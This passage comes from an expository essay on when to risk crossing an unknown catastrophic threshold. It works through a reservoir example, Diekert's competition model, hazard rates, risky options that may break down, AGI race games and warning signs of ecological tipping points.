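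The guarantee takes a very long time to become useful. Ignoring constant factors, the learner asks for help in a share T^(−1/(2n+2)) of rounds, where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Over a million rounds, this share is about 3 percent with one feature and 53 percent with ten. With ten features, reducing it to 1 percent would take 10^44 rounds. Plaut and colleagues say the method is not ready for practical use, but suggest that starting with a stock of recorded examples could improve these figures considerably. They assume that the learner can measure similarity perfectly, but reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains an open problem.

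### When the test or the mentor does not know

If nobody has met a danger before, there may be no one to ask about it and no test that works. The OECD's chapter accepts that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows more precisely that the option value can never exceed the value of the information.

An unreliable test can still be worth waiting for. Suppose the reservoir's test is a year away and may reveal nothing, in which case there will never be another. With the same numbers as before, the owner should stay at 0.2 this year if the test has more than about a 30 percent chance of working. If it fails, the owner faces the original problem again and should then probe to 0.4. Here, unlike in Diekert's model, the right plan can be to wait and probe later.

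A wrong test result is more dangerous than no result. Suppose the test is usually exact but sometimes puts the threshold too high, and that these errors are equally likely wherever the threshold lies. An owner who pumps up to the level the test reports does better than one who probes to 0.4 immediately, as long as the test is wrong less than about 31 percent of the time. The owner can tolerate this many errors partly because a ruined reservoir yields nothing rather than a loss. If ruin instead brought a payoff of −1 every year, the owner should never probe without a test, and trusting the test would beat staying at 0.2 only if it were wrong less than about 20 percent of the time.

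Mentors raise a harder problem, because the guarantees only compare the learner with the mentor. A learner that does as well as a mentor heading for catastrophe is heading for one too. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that where none exists it may be better to give up the application, which for the reservoir means never probing.

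Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may keep a learner safe without understanding the danger. In a complicated environment, people may avoid a disastrous sequence of actions only because it is complex and unfamiliar, and they might see nothing wrong with it if asked to approve it. A learner that copies such a mentor is therefore safer than one that acts freely unless the mentor objects. But copying protects the learner only while it keeps to what the mentor usually does. For example, a previous owner who pumped at 0.2 for thirty years can show that 0.2 is safe, but knows no more than the new owner about whether 0.3 is.

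## How the hazard rate changes the answer

If an owner pumps safely at 0.2 for thirty years, the danger of going just above 0.2 stays the same. If the owner then steps up to 0.3 and survives, the next unit of increase may be more or less dangerous than the last, because it falls in a different part of the prior. Diekert assumes that it is never less dangerous. The uniform prior satisfies this assumption because its hazard rate keeps rising, but many plausible beliefs do not.

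### Three owners at the same level

Three owners have each safely reached a use of 0.2 a year from their own reservoir, which can supply at most 1 a year. All three face a hazard rate of 1.25 at that level and differ only in their beliefs about higher levels. The payoff is the square root of the amount used, β is 0.8 and ruin is worth nothing, so staying at 0.2 is worth 2.24 to each owner.

| Hazard rate above 0.2 | Chance of surviving a step d | Hazard rate at 0.4 | Best new level | Risk of catastrophe | Value |
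|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1 − 1.25d | 1.67 | 0.40 | 25% | 2.53 |
| Constant | e^(−1.25d) | 1.25 | 0.56 | 36% | 2.66 |
| Falling | [0.2 / (0.2 + d)]^0.25 | 0.63 | 1 | 33% | 3.67 |

The first owner has the familiar uniform prior. The second has an exponential one, which statisticians call memoryless: however far this owner gets, the next 0.01 is as dangerous as the last. The owner stops all the same, because extra water becomes less valuable. With square-root payoffs, a small increase in use raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(2s) per unit, and by the stopping condition this must exceed βh. The edge of the stopping region is therefore at

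s = 1 / (2βh)

which is 0.5 here, compared with 0.385 for the first owner.

For the third owner, the hazard rate at level s is 0.25/s. The proportional gain, 0.5/s, and the discounted risk, 0.2/s, shrink in the same proportion as the level rises, so a small step that is worthwhile at a level of 0.2 is worthwhile at every level. This owner therefore takes the whole reservoir.

Knowing how dangerous the next small step is therefore isn't enough for an owner to decide how far to go. The owner also needs to know how the danger changes further up, and can't learn that by staying at 0.2.

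### When a small step loses and a large one gains

Suppose survival declines faster in the third case, so that the chance of surviving a step is (s/(s + d))^0.7. The hazard rate is then 0.7/s and the discounted risk is 0.56/s, slightly more than the gain of 0.5/s. No small step is worthwhile at any level, but large steps can be, as the following values show. They take the present yearly payoff as 1, so staying put is worth 5.

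| New level | Risk of catastrophe | First year's payoff | Expected later payoffs | Total | Total if the owner must survive before using water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0% | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Doubled | 38% | 1.41 | 3.48 | 4.90 | 4.35 |
| Tripled | 54% | 1.73 | 3.21 | 4.94 | 4.01 |
| Quadrupled | 62% | 2.00 | 3.03 | 5.03 | 3.79 |
| Ten times higher | 80% | 3.16 | 2.52 | 5.69 | 3.15 |

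Doubling the level loses value, while quadrupling it gains a little. The break-even point is about 3.7 times the current level, and beyond that a larger increase is always better. An owner whose reservoir can supply at most 1 should therefore raise the level to 1 if the current safe level is below about 0.27, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

The whole gain comes from the year of water that the owner gets even if the step crosses the threshold. Without that year, no step is worth taking, as the last column shows. I would not put much weight on the example for real dangers, because most of them would do damage before the year ended. The year of water can also break the rule for a constant hazard rate. At the edge of 0.5, staying put is worth 3.54, but if the reservoir could supply 20, pumping all of it in a single year would yield a payoff of 4.47.

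Johari and Schmit (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, prove a general rule for the case where the decision-maker must survive a level to earn its payoff. In their model, a website earns more from a user the more emails it sends, but loses her for good if it exceeds her unknown tolerance, and earns nothing from the email that drives her away. The best plan, as for the reservoir owner who must survive first, is to go at once to the level with the highest product of payoff and survival probability and stay there. Suppose the website planned to send y and later a larger amount z. A user who cannot tolerate y leaves under either plan, and z is by assumption the better choice for every other user, so the website should send z at once. This argument does not depend on the discount factor or the shape of the hazard rate. In the example above, the product of payoff and survival probability falls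 at every level, so no step is worthwhile.

The rule requires a fixed threshold. Johari and Schmit also consider a tolerance that takes a new random value with each email, so that surviving one email reveals nothing about the next. The best level is still constant, but it depends on patience. With the payoffs and prior of the reservoir example, the best level falls from one third to 0.13 at a discount factor of 0.8 and to 0.04 at 0.95, because the website runs the same risk with every email.

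### How the stopping region breaks up

A hazard rate can fall simply because the owner does not know what kind of reservoir they have. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, examined air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jet aircraft. The failure rate in the pooled data appeared to fall over time, although each aircraft's own rate was constant. The long spells without failure came mostly from the more reliable aircraft.

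Pooling can even hide wear. In an example from Gurland and Sethuraman's *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates* (1994), 70 percent of the items have a rising failure rate and 30 percent have a low, constant one. The pooled rate starts to fall while about half of the items that wear out are still working.

The same arithmetic applies to a single object of unknown quality. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) stresses that such an object's survival is evidence that it is robust but does not make it robust.

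Suppose the owner thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the reservoir is fragile, with a constant hazard rate of 20, and a 10 percent chance that it is robust, with a constant hazard rate of 0.5. The average threshold is 0.05 if it is fragile and 2 if it is robust. The hazard rate for this owner starts at about 18 and falls towards 0.5 as safe steps make a fragile reservoir less likely. To exclude the free year, suppose also that the owner must survive a step before using any water.

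| Safe level | Chance that the reservoir is robust | Risk in going to 1 | Value of going to 1 | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23% | 86% | 0.71 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 72% | 1.40 | 1.58 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 43% | 2.84 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 22% | 3.89 | 3.54 |

The stopping region now has two parts. An owner between about 0.03 and 0.12 should stay there, and so should an owner at 1 or above. An owner between 0.12 and 1 should go straight to 1.

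An owner with a safe level of 0.1 will therefore never find out whether the reservoir is robust. A neighbour with the same beliefs but a safe level of 0.2, perhaps because a previous owner had already used that much, should accept a 43 percent risk of ruin to use five times as much. The best step also no longer always shrinks as the safe level rises: it is about 0.01 at a safe level of 0.02, zero at 0.1 and 0.8 at 0.2.

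The upper part of the stopping region exists because even a robust reservoir has a hazard rate of 0.5. Ord's related point about lifespans is that the estimated hazard keeps falling in the long run only if the true rate might be arbitrarily close to zero.

Each of these owners still probes once or never, because the argument against splitting a step holds for any hazard rate. Diekert assumes in his appendix that the hazard rate never falls, but he uses this assumption only to show that the stopping region has a single edge.

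Diekert's argument about the shape covers only tiny steps, and the example with the exponent of 0.7 shows that considering only tiny steps can give the wrong answer. A slightly different argument covers steps of every size. A step of size d from level s multiplies the payoff by u(s + d)/u(s), and this ratio shrinks as s rises. If the hazard rate never falls, the chance of surviving the step does not improve as s rises. So if a step of size d is not worth taking from one level, it is not worth taking from any higher level. Since this is true for every d, the stopping region has no gaps.

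Diekert's assumption therefore doesn't undermine the advice to probe at once, but it does undermine the advice about who should probe. It excludes owners who are seriously unsure whether the resource is fragile or robust, as many real owners must be.

### An option that may be deadly

Some dangers don't depend on a level that people can raise gradually. A new type of equipment may be sound or defective, and people either use it or not. The question is then how likely a defect must be before they should avoid the equipment.

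Suppose a safe option pays 1 a year forever. A risky option pays r, which is more than 1, but with probability p it is bad. A bad option brings ruin at a constant rate λ per year, and ruin ends all payoffs, including those of the safe option. A good option never does any harm. With a discount rate of ρ, the safe option is worth 1/ρ. Permanent use of the risky option is worth r/ρ if it is good and r/(ρ + λ) if it is bad, since a constant chance of ruin works like extra discounting. Starting is worthwhile if

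(1 − p) r/ρ + p r/(ρ + λ) ≥ 1/ρ

and solving for p gives

p ≤ (r − 1)(ρ + λ) / (rλ)

With r = 1.2, ρ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.25, so the decision-maker should accept up to a one in four chance that the option is deadly in return for a 20 percent higher income.

This inequality compares using the option forever with never using it. It can omit the plan of trying the option for a few years, because someone who starts never has a reason to stop. A user of a bad option survives t years with probability e^(−λt), so each year of survival lowers p, the probability that the option is bad. If p was low enough to justify starting, it is also low enough to justify continuing.

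A short trial doesn't help someone above the cut-off either. If surviving it would bring p below the cut-off, continuing would then be better than going back, so the trial is worth no more than permanent use, which is not worth starting. If p would still be above the cut-off, the trial loses value throughout. Each year of it adds r − 1 to income but risks losing the safe option, worth 1/ρ, at a rate of pλ. The extra income covers that expected loss only if p is below (r − 1)ρ/λ, which is 0.10 here.

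Between 0.10 and 0.25, then, the decision-maker should start on terms that are unfavourable at first. The table follows someone who starts at 0.20.

| Years survived | Chance that the option is bad | Risk of ruin in the next year | Extra income minus expected loss, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.9% | −0.20 |
| 5 | 13% | 1.3% | −0.06 |
| 10 | 8% | 0.8% | 0.03 |
| 20 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.13 |

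The extra income takes about eight years to cover the expected loss. Over the whole future, starting is worth 20.8 and the safe option is worth 20.

Someone who starts when p is 0.26 makes a small mistake. After a year without ruin, p has fallen to 0.24, and every surviving user is right to continue. Survivors can easily misread this as evidence that they were right to start.

The cut-off also depends on how quickly a bad option causes ruin. If ruin were immediate, the cut-off would be 17 percent. If the chance of ruin were 1 percent a year, the cut-off would be 100 percent. Even an option certain to be bad would then be just worth using, because ruin would usually come so late that discounting removes most of the loss.

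As with the reservoir, the user should try the risky option immediately or never, because using the safe option reveals nothing about the risky one. An owner who survives a step and stays there is out of danger, but the user of a bad option remains at risk while using it and will eventually be ruined if they never stop. The user can end the danger by going back, but in Liski and Salanié's model, going back cannot stop a catastrophe that a hidden crossing has already set in motion. Surviving the risky option suggests that there is no danger at all, whereas the decision-maker in Guillouet and Martimort's model slows down after surviving because the threshold is probably still ahead.

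### Breakdowns that are not the end

The cut-off is a special case of a result by Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*. Their example is the lithium-ion battery, which is lighter than the nickel-cadmium kind that aircraft makers had used before. After suspected battery fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350. In the model, a safe machine costs c per year to run. A risky one costs nothing if it is good, but if it is bad it breaks down at rate λ, and each breakdown costs h. For a single user, Keller and Rady find that the risky machine is worth trying if the probability that it is bad is at most

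(ρ + λ)c / [(ρh + c)λ]

This becomes the cut-off for the deadly option when c is r − 1, the income the safe option gives up, and h is 1/ρ, the value of the safe option.

Yet nothing in their model is irreversible, since after a breakdown the user takes the loss and returns to the safe machine. Ruin affects the decision in the same way as a breakdown whose loss equals everything the safe option would have earned from then on. Irreversibility therefore needs no special treatment in this problem, as long as the estimated loss includes those future earnings.

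Keller and Rady contrast breakdowns with breakthroughs, such as the success of a research project. A researcher who sees no breakthrough grows more pessimistic and may give up. Someone using a risky machine grows more optimistic as it runs without a breakdown, so their beliefs move steadily away from the point at which they should stop. This is also why very short trials are worthless near the cut-off. Someone slightly too pessimistic to start would become only slightly more optimistic and still would not want to continue. The value of the problem therefore has a kink at the cut-off, whereas in most such models it changes smoothly there. In the numerical example, the value falls steadily from 24 to 20 as p rises from 0 to 0.25, then stops falling.

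If good machines also break down occasionally, the user may again stop voluntarily. A single failure does not prove that the machine is bad, so the user may carry on after one failure and give up after several. This is possible only if the user can survive the failures, as in the survival bandit, where a budget absorbs the losses.

Keller and Rady also consider several users who can watch each other's machines. With the same numbers as before, two cooperating users should try the risky machine if the chance that it is bad is at most 36 percent, compared with 25 percent for one alone, because only one of them bears the 1/ρ loss from a breakdown, but both learn from it. If either user's machine could ruin both, joint use would be worthwhile only if that chance was at most about 21 percent, which is lower than the limit for one user alone, because two machines would bring the same disaster twice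 as fast.

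## Impatience and competition

In the reservoir problem, discounting determines when to probe, because any delay postpones the gain. It also affects how far to probe, because the owner gets a year of extra water before any loss. The table shows both effects in the single-owner example, starting from a safe level of 0.2.

| Discount factor β | Best step | Risk of catastrophe | Gain over never probing | Cost of waiting a year, as a share of total value |
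|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 25% | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.147 | 18% | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.136 | 17% | 7.8% | 0.07% |
| 0.999 | 0.134 | 17% | 7.6% | 0.007% |

A less patient owner, with a β of 0.8, takes a step about a third larger than a more patient one with a β of 0.95. Above 0.95, more patience changes the step very little. However patient the owner is, a probe remains worthwhile at any safe level below one third of the range. A successful probe brings more water forever and a crossing loses all the water forever, so giving the distant future more weight increases the gain and the loss in the same proportion, and impatience matters only because of the first year's extra water.

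Postponing the probe by a year reduces the total value by (1 − β)W − u(s), where W is the value of probing now. This loss is 0.059 at a β of 0.8 and falls only to 0.034 as β approaches 1, but the total value of the reservoir grows without limit, so the loss becomes trivial by comparison. A patient owner is still right to probe at once, but even a small benefit from waiting can justify a delay. For example, a year of study that makes the step safer must cut the risk by about 3 percentage points to justify the wait at a β of 0.8, but by only 0.06 points at 0.99.

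Impatience matters much more when the harm arrives late, because discounting then shrinks the loss more than the gain. With an average delay of 50 years and no catastrophe already pending, the edge of the stopping region is at 0.64 for an owner who discounts at 5 percent a year, 0.43 at 1 percent and 0.34 at 0.1 percent.

### If future welfare counts in full

Some people reject discounting because they think welfare matters equally whenever it occurs. With β equal to 1, every plan that might preserve the reservoir has an infinite expected total, so they need another way to compare plans. One way is to compare running totals, by which an owner who probes now stays 0.034 ahead, on average, of one who probes a year later. Another is to compare long-run yearly averages, by which a probe in a thousand years is as good as one today. Both methods give the same final level of one third, so rejecting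 discounting weakens the advice about timing but leaves the advice about size almost unchanged.

An owner at 0.2 who cares equally about all generations should still accept a 17 percent risk of ruining the reservoir for all of them, because they would all benefit from the extra water too. If ruin were worse, with a payoff of −1 every year, the edge of the stopping region would fall to 0.11 for this owner, who should then stay put.

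Even a perfectly patient person has a reason to give later payoffs less weight, since there may be nobody left to enjoy them. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) assume a constant chance M per period that humanity dies out. A payoff t periods ahead then counts for (1 − M)^t of the same payoff today. A purely selfish person also discounts for their own chance of dying. A family that replaces its dead can disregard that chance, but it still discounts for M because it can't replace its members after extinction.

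Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who acknowledge a greater risk of extinction become more impatient and so have less incentive to prevent it. The arithmetic supports this for small reductions in risk. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, humanity can expect to last about 100 more years, and cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point adds 11. With a yearly risk of 10 percent, the same cut adds about a tenth of a year. Removing the risk altogether would be worth far more in either case, so their conclusion should not discourage anyone who can do that.

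For the reservoir, raising M from 0.1 to 1 percent a year increases the best step only from 0.134 to 0.136. With the 50-year delay, the same increase moves the edge of the stopping region from 0.34 to 0.43. M should include only dangers the owner can't avoid, because the survival probability of the step already accounts for the threshold.

Having no safe level can make people much more willing to take risks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people who already exist and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Its models include discounting, but Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and this lack of a safe option probably explains more of the result than impatience does. If the reservoir's owner had a 2 percent chance of dying each year and cared about nobody else,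 β would be 0.98 and the best step 0.139, but the owner could still stay safely at 0.2.

### Several users of one reservoir

Diekert next supposes that N identical users share the reservoir. Each gets an equal share of the safe level and can take extra water. Salt comes in if their total use passes the threshold. If the reservoir survives, they share the new safe level equally from the next year on. If they claim more water than there is, they divide what there is equally.

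Diekert looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no user could do better by changing only their own. Even when the threshold is known, a user might cross it deliberately to take what the others have left. With β at 0.8, a single owner would cross the threshold only if it were below 0.04, while ten users will reliably respect it only if it is above 0.29. When nobody knows where the threshold is, Diekert finds two kinds of equilibrium.

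In the aggressive equilibrium, everyone empties the reservoir immediately. A user who expects this can't save the reservoir by holding back and may as well take a share. Diekert says the others each take an equal part of what remains, but the argument works only if each of them claims all of it. Suppose two users have a safe level of 0.3 and one takes only half of the remaining water. If the other holds back, the reservoir has a 50 percent chance of surviving and that user can expect a payoff of 1.53, compared with 0.71 from taking the other half.

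The cautious equilibrium resembles the single owner's plan. If the safe level is high enough, all the users stay there. If it is lower, they take one joint step in the first year and, if the reservoir survives, never take another. The argument against splitting a step applies to each user much as it does to a single owner.

How far they go depends on three forces. Write d for the joint step and x for the new total, s + d. When all users act alike, each chooses the step for which

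u'(x/N) + [β / (1 − β)] × [L_s'(d) u(x/N) + L_s(d) u'(x/N) / N] = 0

The first term is the immediate gain from taking a little more water, which goes entirely to the user who takes it. The second is the added risk of ruin, but each user considers only their own loss. Both lead users to take more than is best for the group. The third is the later benefit of a higher safe level. Each user must share this benefit with everyone else, which leads them to take less, much as people explore less when others would benefit from what they discover.

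### Why competition works like impatience

For square-root payoffs and a uniform prior from 0 to 1, Diekert's formula for the joint step is

d = {[(1 − β)N + β] − [(1 − β)N + 3β]s} / (3β)

Let m stand for (1 − β)N + β. Dividing the top and bottom by m gives

d = [1 − (1 + 2β/m)s] / (3β/m)

This is the single owner's formula with β/m in place of β. In this example, then, N users behave like one user whose discount factor is

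β / [(1 − β)N + β]

This equivalence follows from Diekert's formulas, though he does not state it. In other words, having N users multiplies the discount rate, (1 − β)/β, by N. With β at 0.8, that rate is 25 percent a year for one user and 125 percent for five. The table shows the consequences, starting from a safe level of 0.2.

| Users | Equivalent β for one user | Joint step | Risk of catastrophe | Combined value, relative to the best joint plan |
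|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 33% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 58% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 100% | 40% |

With ten users, even the cautious equilibrium at this safe level empties the reservoir. Five users leave themselves some chance, but the opportunity to probe makes them slightly worse off than if they all stayed at 0.2 forever, which would be worth 88 percent of the best joint plan.

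Competition has the same effect on a group's joint plan as multiplying its discount rate by N, for any payoffs and beliefs, not only for square roots and a uniform prior. This is because, in the condition with the three forces, the risk of ruin and the later benefit both have 1/N of the weight they would have if the users decided jointly, while the immediate gain keeps its full weight.

This also helps with a question Diekert leaves open. He says that, without further assumptions, he can't rule out that competing users sometimes probe too little. At the group's best level of probing, the added risk outweighs the later benefit, and only the immediate gain makes up the difference. Giving less weight to everything except the immediate gain must then make each user want to go further. So a given group never probes too little in the cautious equilibrium, provided the condition has a single solution,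 as Diekert assumes elsewhere. Adding another user could still change the joint step in either direction, because it also changes how much water each user has.

Since competition multiplies the discount rate, it does little harm when that rate is tiny. Starting from a safe level of 0.2, it takes 10 users to empty the reservoir when the discount factor β is 0.8, 48 when it is 0.95 and 248 when it is 0.99.

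I would be careful about relying on patience, however, because this result depends on equal sharing, under which anyone who takes extra water enjoys it alone for only one year. If users could keep their larger shares permanently, patience wouldn't restrain them much, because the private gain would last as long as the shared loss. Five users would then raise the total to 0.86 at a β of 0.8, and still to 0.71 as β approached 1, compared with 0.40 and 0.33 for a single owner.

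Competition can also remove the reason for small steps. When the water left after a crossing is still usable, a single owner advances gradually. Diekert finds that two competing users instead take only one step at a β of 0.75 or 0.95, because neither counts the damage that overshooting does to the other. They take several steps only when β is about 0.998 or higher.

### Which equilibrium to expect

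Every user prefers the cautious equilibrium, but each must trust the others to choose it. In Diekert's example with ten users, caution is the better choice over a wide range of safe levels, even for a user who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that all the others will be aggressive.

At a safe level of 0.7, where the cautious plan is to stay put, the figure is higher still. If the others will either all hold back or all claim everything, a user does better by staying put unless the chance that they claim everything exceeds about 93 percent. A user who wrongly trusts the others to hold back loses little, because the reservoir is doomed anyway and joining in would have brought only a slightly larger final share.

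That calculation assumes that the others all act alike, but a single aggressive user is enough to ruin the reservoir. If the other nine decide independently this year, staying put is better only if each has less than about a 17 percent chance of being aggressive. Staying put is therefore the worse choice even if each of the nine is 80 percent likely to behave well.

The experimental evidence is also mixed. Diekert cites a laboratory study by Bochet and colleagues in which participants failed to coordinate on the cautious equilibrium of a similar game, but he could not tell whether they were able to communicate. Other experiments have found communication to be crucial.

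Users who can respond to each other's past behaviour may do better than either equilibrium. They could agree on the step that is best for the group and threaten to empty the reservoir the next year if anyone exceeds it. With β at 0.8 and a safe level of 0.2, a user who breaks the agreement does best to take everything the others leave. With five users, the payoff from doing so is 0.82, compared with 1.13 from keeping the agreement. The two payoffs are equal with ten users, and the agreement fails with eleven. Diekert notes that users might prefer to renegotiate rather than carry out the threat, but he thinks a contract that binds them for two periods would probably be enough.

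### A race in which ruin deters nobody

A model from December 2025 describes a race between two states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The state that deploys it first pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, wins a prize V. The probability that it is safe is π. If it is not, both states suffer a loss D, whichever of them deployed it. When the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

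Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. Leading is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

Suppose the cost is 1, the prize is 4, the loss is 50 and the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe. The leader expects −2.4 and the follower −5, so each state wants to lead, even though both would get zero if neither deployed. A state that compared deployment with no deployment would need a prize of at least 6.7 to deploy, but the race begins at a prize of 1.1. Increasing the loss to 500 raises the first threshold to 57 and leaves the second unchanged.

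The result follows from the assumption that if one state holds back, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. A state that holds back therefore gives up the prize without preventing the danger. In the model's contrasting case of nuclear deterrence, holding back does preserve peace, so the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with the damage a war would do.

The users in Diekert's model also share their ruin, so sharing alone can't explain why ruin fails to deter the racers. In his cautious equilibrium, each user holds back expecting the others to do the same, and together they preserve the reservoir. In the aggressive equilibrium, the reservoir is lost whatever any one user does, so its value drops out of each user's decision, just as D drops out of each racer's. The 2025 model in effect starts from the aggressive case.

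The incentive to race is also stronger because the winner keeps the whole prize. If the loser received a share S of it, leading would be better only if (1 − 2S)πV exceeded I. With the original numbers, a share of about 45 percent would delay deployment until it was worth the risk for the two states together, and an equal split would remove the incentive to be first.

States' confidence in the safety of their own systems has the opposite effect. If each state thinks its own system is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 80 percent, it expects to lose 6 by leading and 10 by following, so it prefers to lead even if there is no prize. A larger catastrophe then gives each state more reason to race.

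### When restraint can hold

In another model, restraint by both sides reduces the danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. One of them will certainly build AGI, but both suffer the loss from a catastrophe, c, only if at least one accelerates.

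Suppose the first country to succeed receives 10 and the other 2, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent. The advantage is worth 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. If the shared loss c is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each should accelerate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is 5, a country should be careful if it expects its rival to be careful. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too, because it will bear the loss either way. As with the reservoir, there are two equilibria, and the better one, in which both countries are careful, is possible because the shared loss exceeds the advantage of accelerating.

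Careful development can be stable even with the smaller cost if AGI is some way off. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance in each round that nobody builds it, and that each country chooses one strategy for the whole race. In Abraham and colleagues' formula, both countries can remain careful if, until AGI is built, careful development earns each at least 0.16 more per round than accelerating alone would. If accelerating earns more during that time, a long race makes restraint harder.

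The conclusion is similar when the countries can also decide not to build at all. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assigns a value of zero to the outcome where neither builds. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if the probability of catastrophe is above W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from a catastrophe. This threshold is 10 percent if D is nine times W, and 50 percent if they are equal. The value of losing the race doesn't affect it, because a country that expects its rival to hold back doesn't expect to lose.

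*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which the hard part is giving each side good reason to expect restraint from the other. Abraham and colleagues stress verification because, in every version of their game, a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to do so.

Trust may not be enough to make the outcome safe. In these models, countries choose between going ahead and holding back, or between careful and accelerated development, so they cannot hold back partway. In Diekert's model, users choose how far to go, and five users who trust one another to follow the cautious plan still take a 58 percent risk of ruin.

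## Whether real dangers give warning

The advice to probe once or never assumes that a threshold gives no sign before someone crosses it. But many real dangers give signs. A test well near the coast may turn brackish before the main supply does, and a patient usually feels sick before a drug does lasting damage.

Warnings make a large difference in the reservoir example. Suppose, as usual, that the safe level is 0.3, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from there to 1, and β is 0.8. Without warnings, the best plan is a single step to 0.392, which carries a 13 percent risk of ruin and is worth 2.80. Suppose instead that a test well turns brackish whenever pumping comes within 0.1 of the threshold. The owner can stay at 0.3 for a year and watch the well, then go up by 0.1 a year until it turns brackish, and stop there. This plan has no risk and is worth 3.39. The once-or-never proof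 does not rule it out, because the owner now learns from a year at one level whether the next step is safe.

If the well doesn't work, an owner who follows the same plan gets no warning and has an 86 percent chance of ruining the reservoir on the way to 0.9. The plan is then worth 2.26, compared with 2.74 for staying at 0.3. Climbing is better than the single step as long as the chance of a useless well is below about 52 percent. If ruin brings a payoff of −1 every year instead of zero, the owner should never probe without warnings, and climbing is better than staying put only if the chance of a useless well is below about 23 percent.

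### Thresholds in ecosystems

In 2020 a team led by the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand searched for thresholds in 4,601 field experiments, which earlier researchers had combined into 36 sets. Each experiment compared an ecosystem under some pressure, such as warming or added fertiliser, with a similar one left alone. If damage is gradual, responses should grow steadily with the pressure. If there is a threshold, they should at some point scatter widely or split into two groups, because some ecosystems will have crossed it and others will not.

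The response depended on the strength of the pressure in 23 of the 36 sets. The scatter changed with the pressure in eight, but in two of those it shrank, and in three it grew only at the highest pressures. The other three of the eight fitted a threshold, and concerned the effects of land use on mammals, warming on corals and fertiliser on microbes. No set split into two groups. Three positive results is not many, because chance alone would produce about two in 36 tests at the usual 5 percent standard.

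Hillebrand writes in the University of Oldenburg's *No safe operating space* that the thresholds may be absent, or may exist but be undetectable by the method. To see which was more likely, the team ran the same tests on simulated data with thresholds built in. The tests found the thresholds when the data were clean but missed them once there was moderate noise. Thresholds are hard to detect partly because each dataset pools many ecosystems. If one lake tips at a low level of fertiliser and another at a high level, the pooled results show a gradual change even though each lake changes abruptly.

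The two explanations lead to opposite policies. If ecosystems have no thresholds, people can raise the pressure a little, measure the harm and decide whether to go on. If thresholds exist but are hidden, those measurements can wrongly suggest that it is safe to go on, and the ecosystem is much like the reservoir. The experiments cannot settle which explanation is true, and they rarely ran for more than a few tens of generations of the organisms involved, so they could have missed a collapse that takes longer to develop.

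Hillebrand's co-author Ian Donohue instead wants to abandon the idea of a safe operating space, because it suggests that small pressures do no harm. Some ecosystems in the data changed more than fivefold under the weakest pressures. The reservoir model assumes that there is a safe level to return to, which ecosystems like these may not have.

Individual collapses are better evidence that thresholds exist. Diekert lists Canadian cod, capelin in the Barents Sea and lakes damaged by farm runoff. Walker and Meyers (2004) compiled a database of such shifts, partly to distinguish ecosystems that have two stable states from those that only changed a lot. But a collection of collapses can't show how common thresholds are, because it leaves out fisheries where heavier fishing did only gradual harm. It also doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted the collapses.

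How people use resources is even weaker evidence of whether dangers give warning. Diekert concedes that people seldom raise their level of use just once. They may increase it gradually because they see warnings, but they may also lack the means to expand faster, or be acting unwisely.

### False alarms and missed ones

A model of lake pollution that Li and colleagues review helps to explain why some thresholds give warning and others do not. The amount of nutrients in the water, x, changes according to

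dx/dt = u − δx + v x^α / (z^α + x^α)

Here u is the pollution entering the lake and δx is what the lake loses. The last term is the lake's release of stored nutrients, which is at most v. The release switches from low to high around the level z, and α sets how sharp the switch is. The table gives the release as a share of its maximum.

| Sharpness α | At 50% of z | At 80% of z | At 90% of z |
|---|---|---|---|
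| 2 | 20% | 39% | 45% |
| 5 | 3% | 25% | 37% |
| 50 | 0% | 0.001% | 0.5% |

If the switch is gentle, anyone who measures the release will see it growing long before the lake reaches z, but if the switch is very sharp, there is almost nothing to measure even at 90 percent of z.

Ecologists have also looked for a subtler sign, called critical slowing down. After a small disturbance, such as a storm that washes in extra nutrients, the lake returns to its normal state at a rate of δ minus the slope of the release curve. As the slope steepens, the lake recovers more slowly, and it tips when the rate reaches zero. A lake that recovers slowly carries more of each year's disturbance into the next, so successive measurements become more alike and fluctuate more widely. But if the release starts all at once at the threshold, the slope below the threshold is zero, so the lake recovers at the same rate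 δ until it reaches the threshold, with no detectable slowing down.

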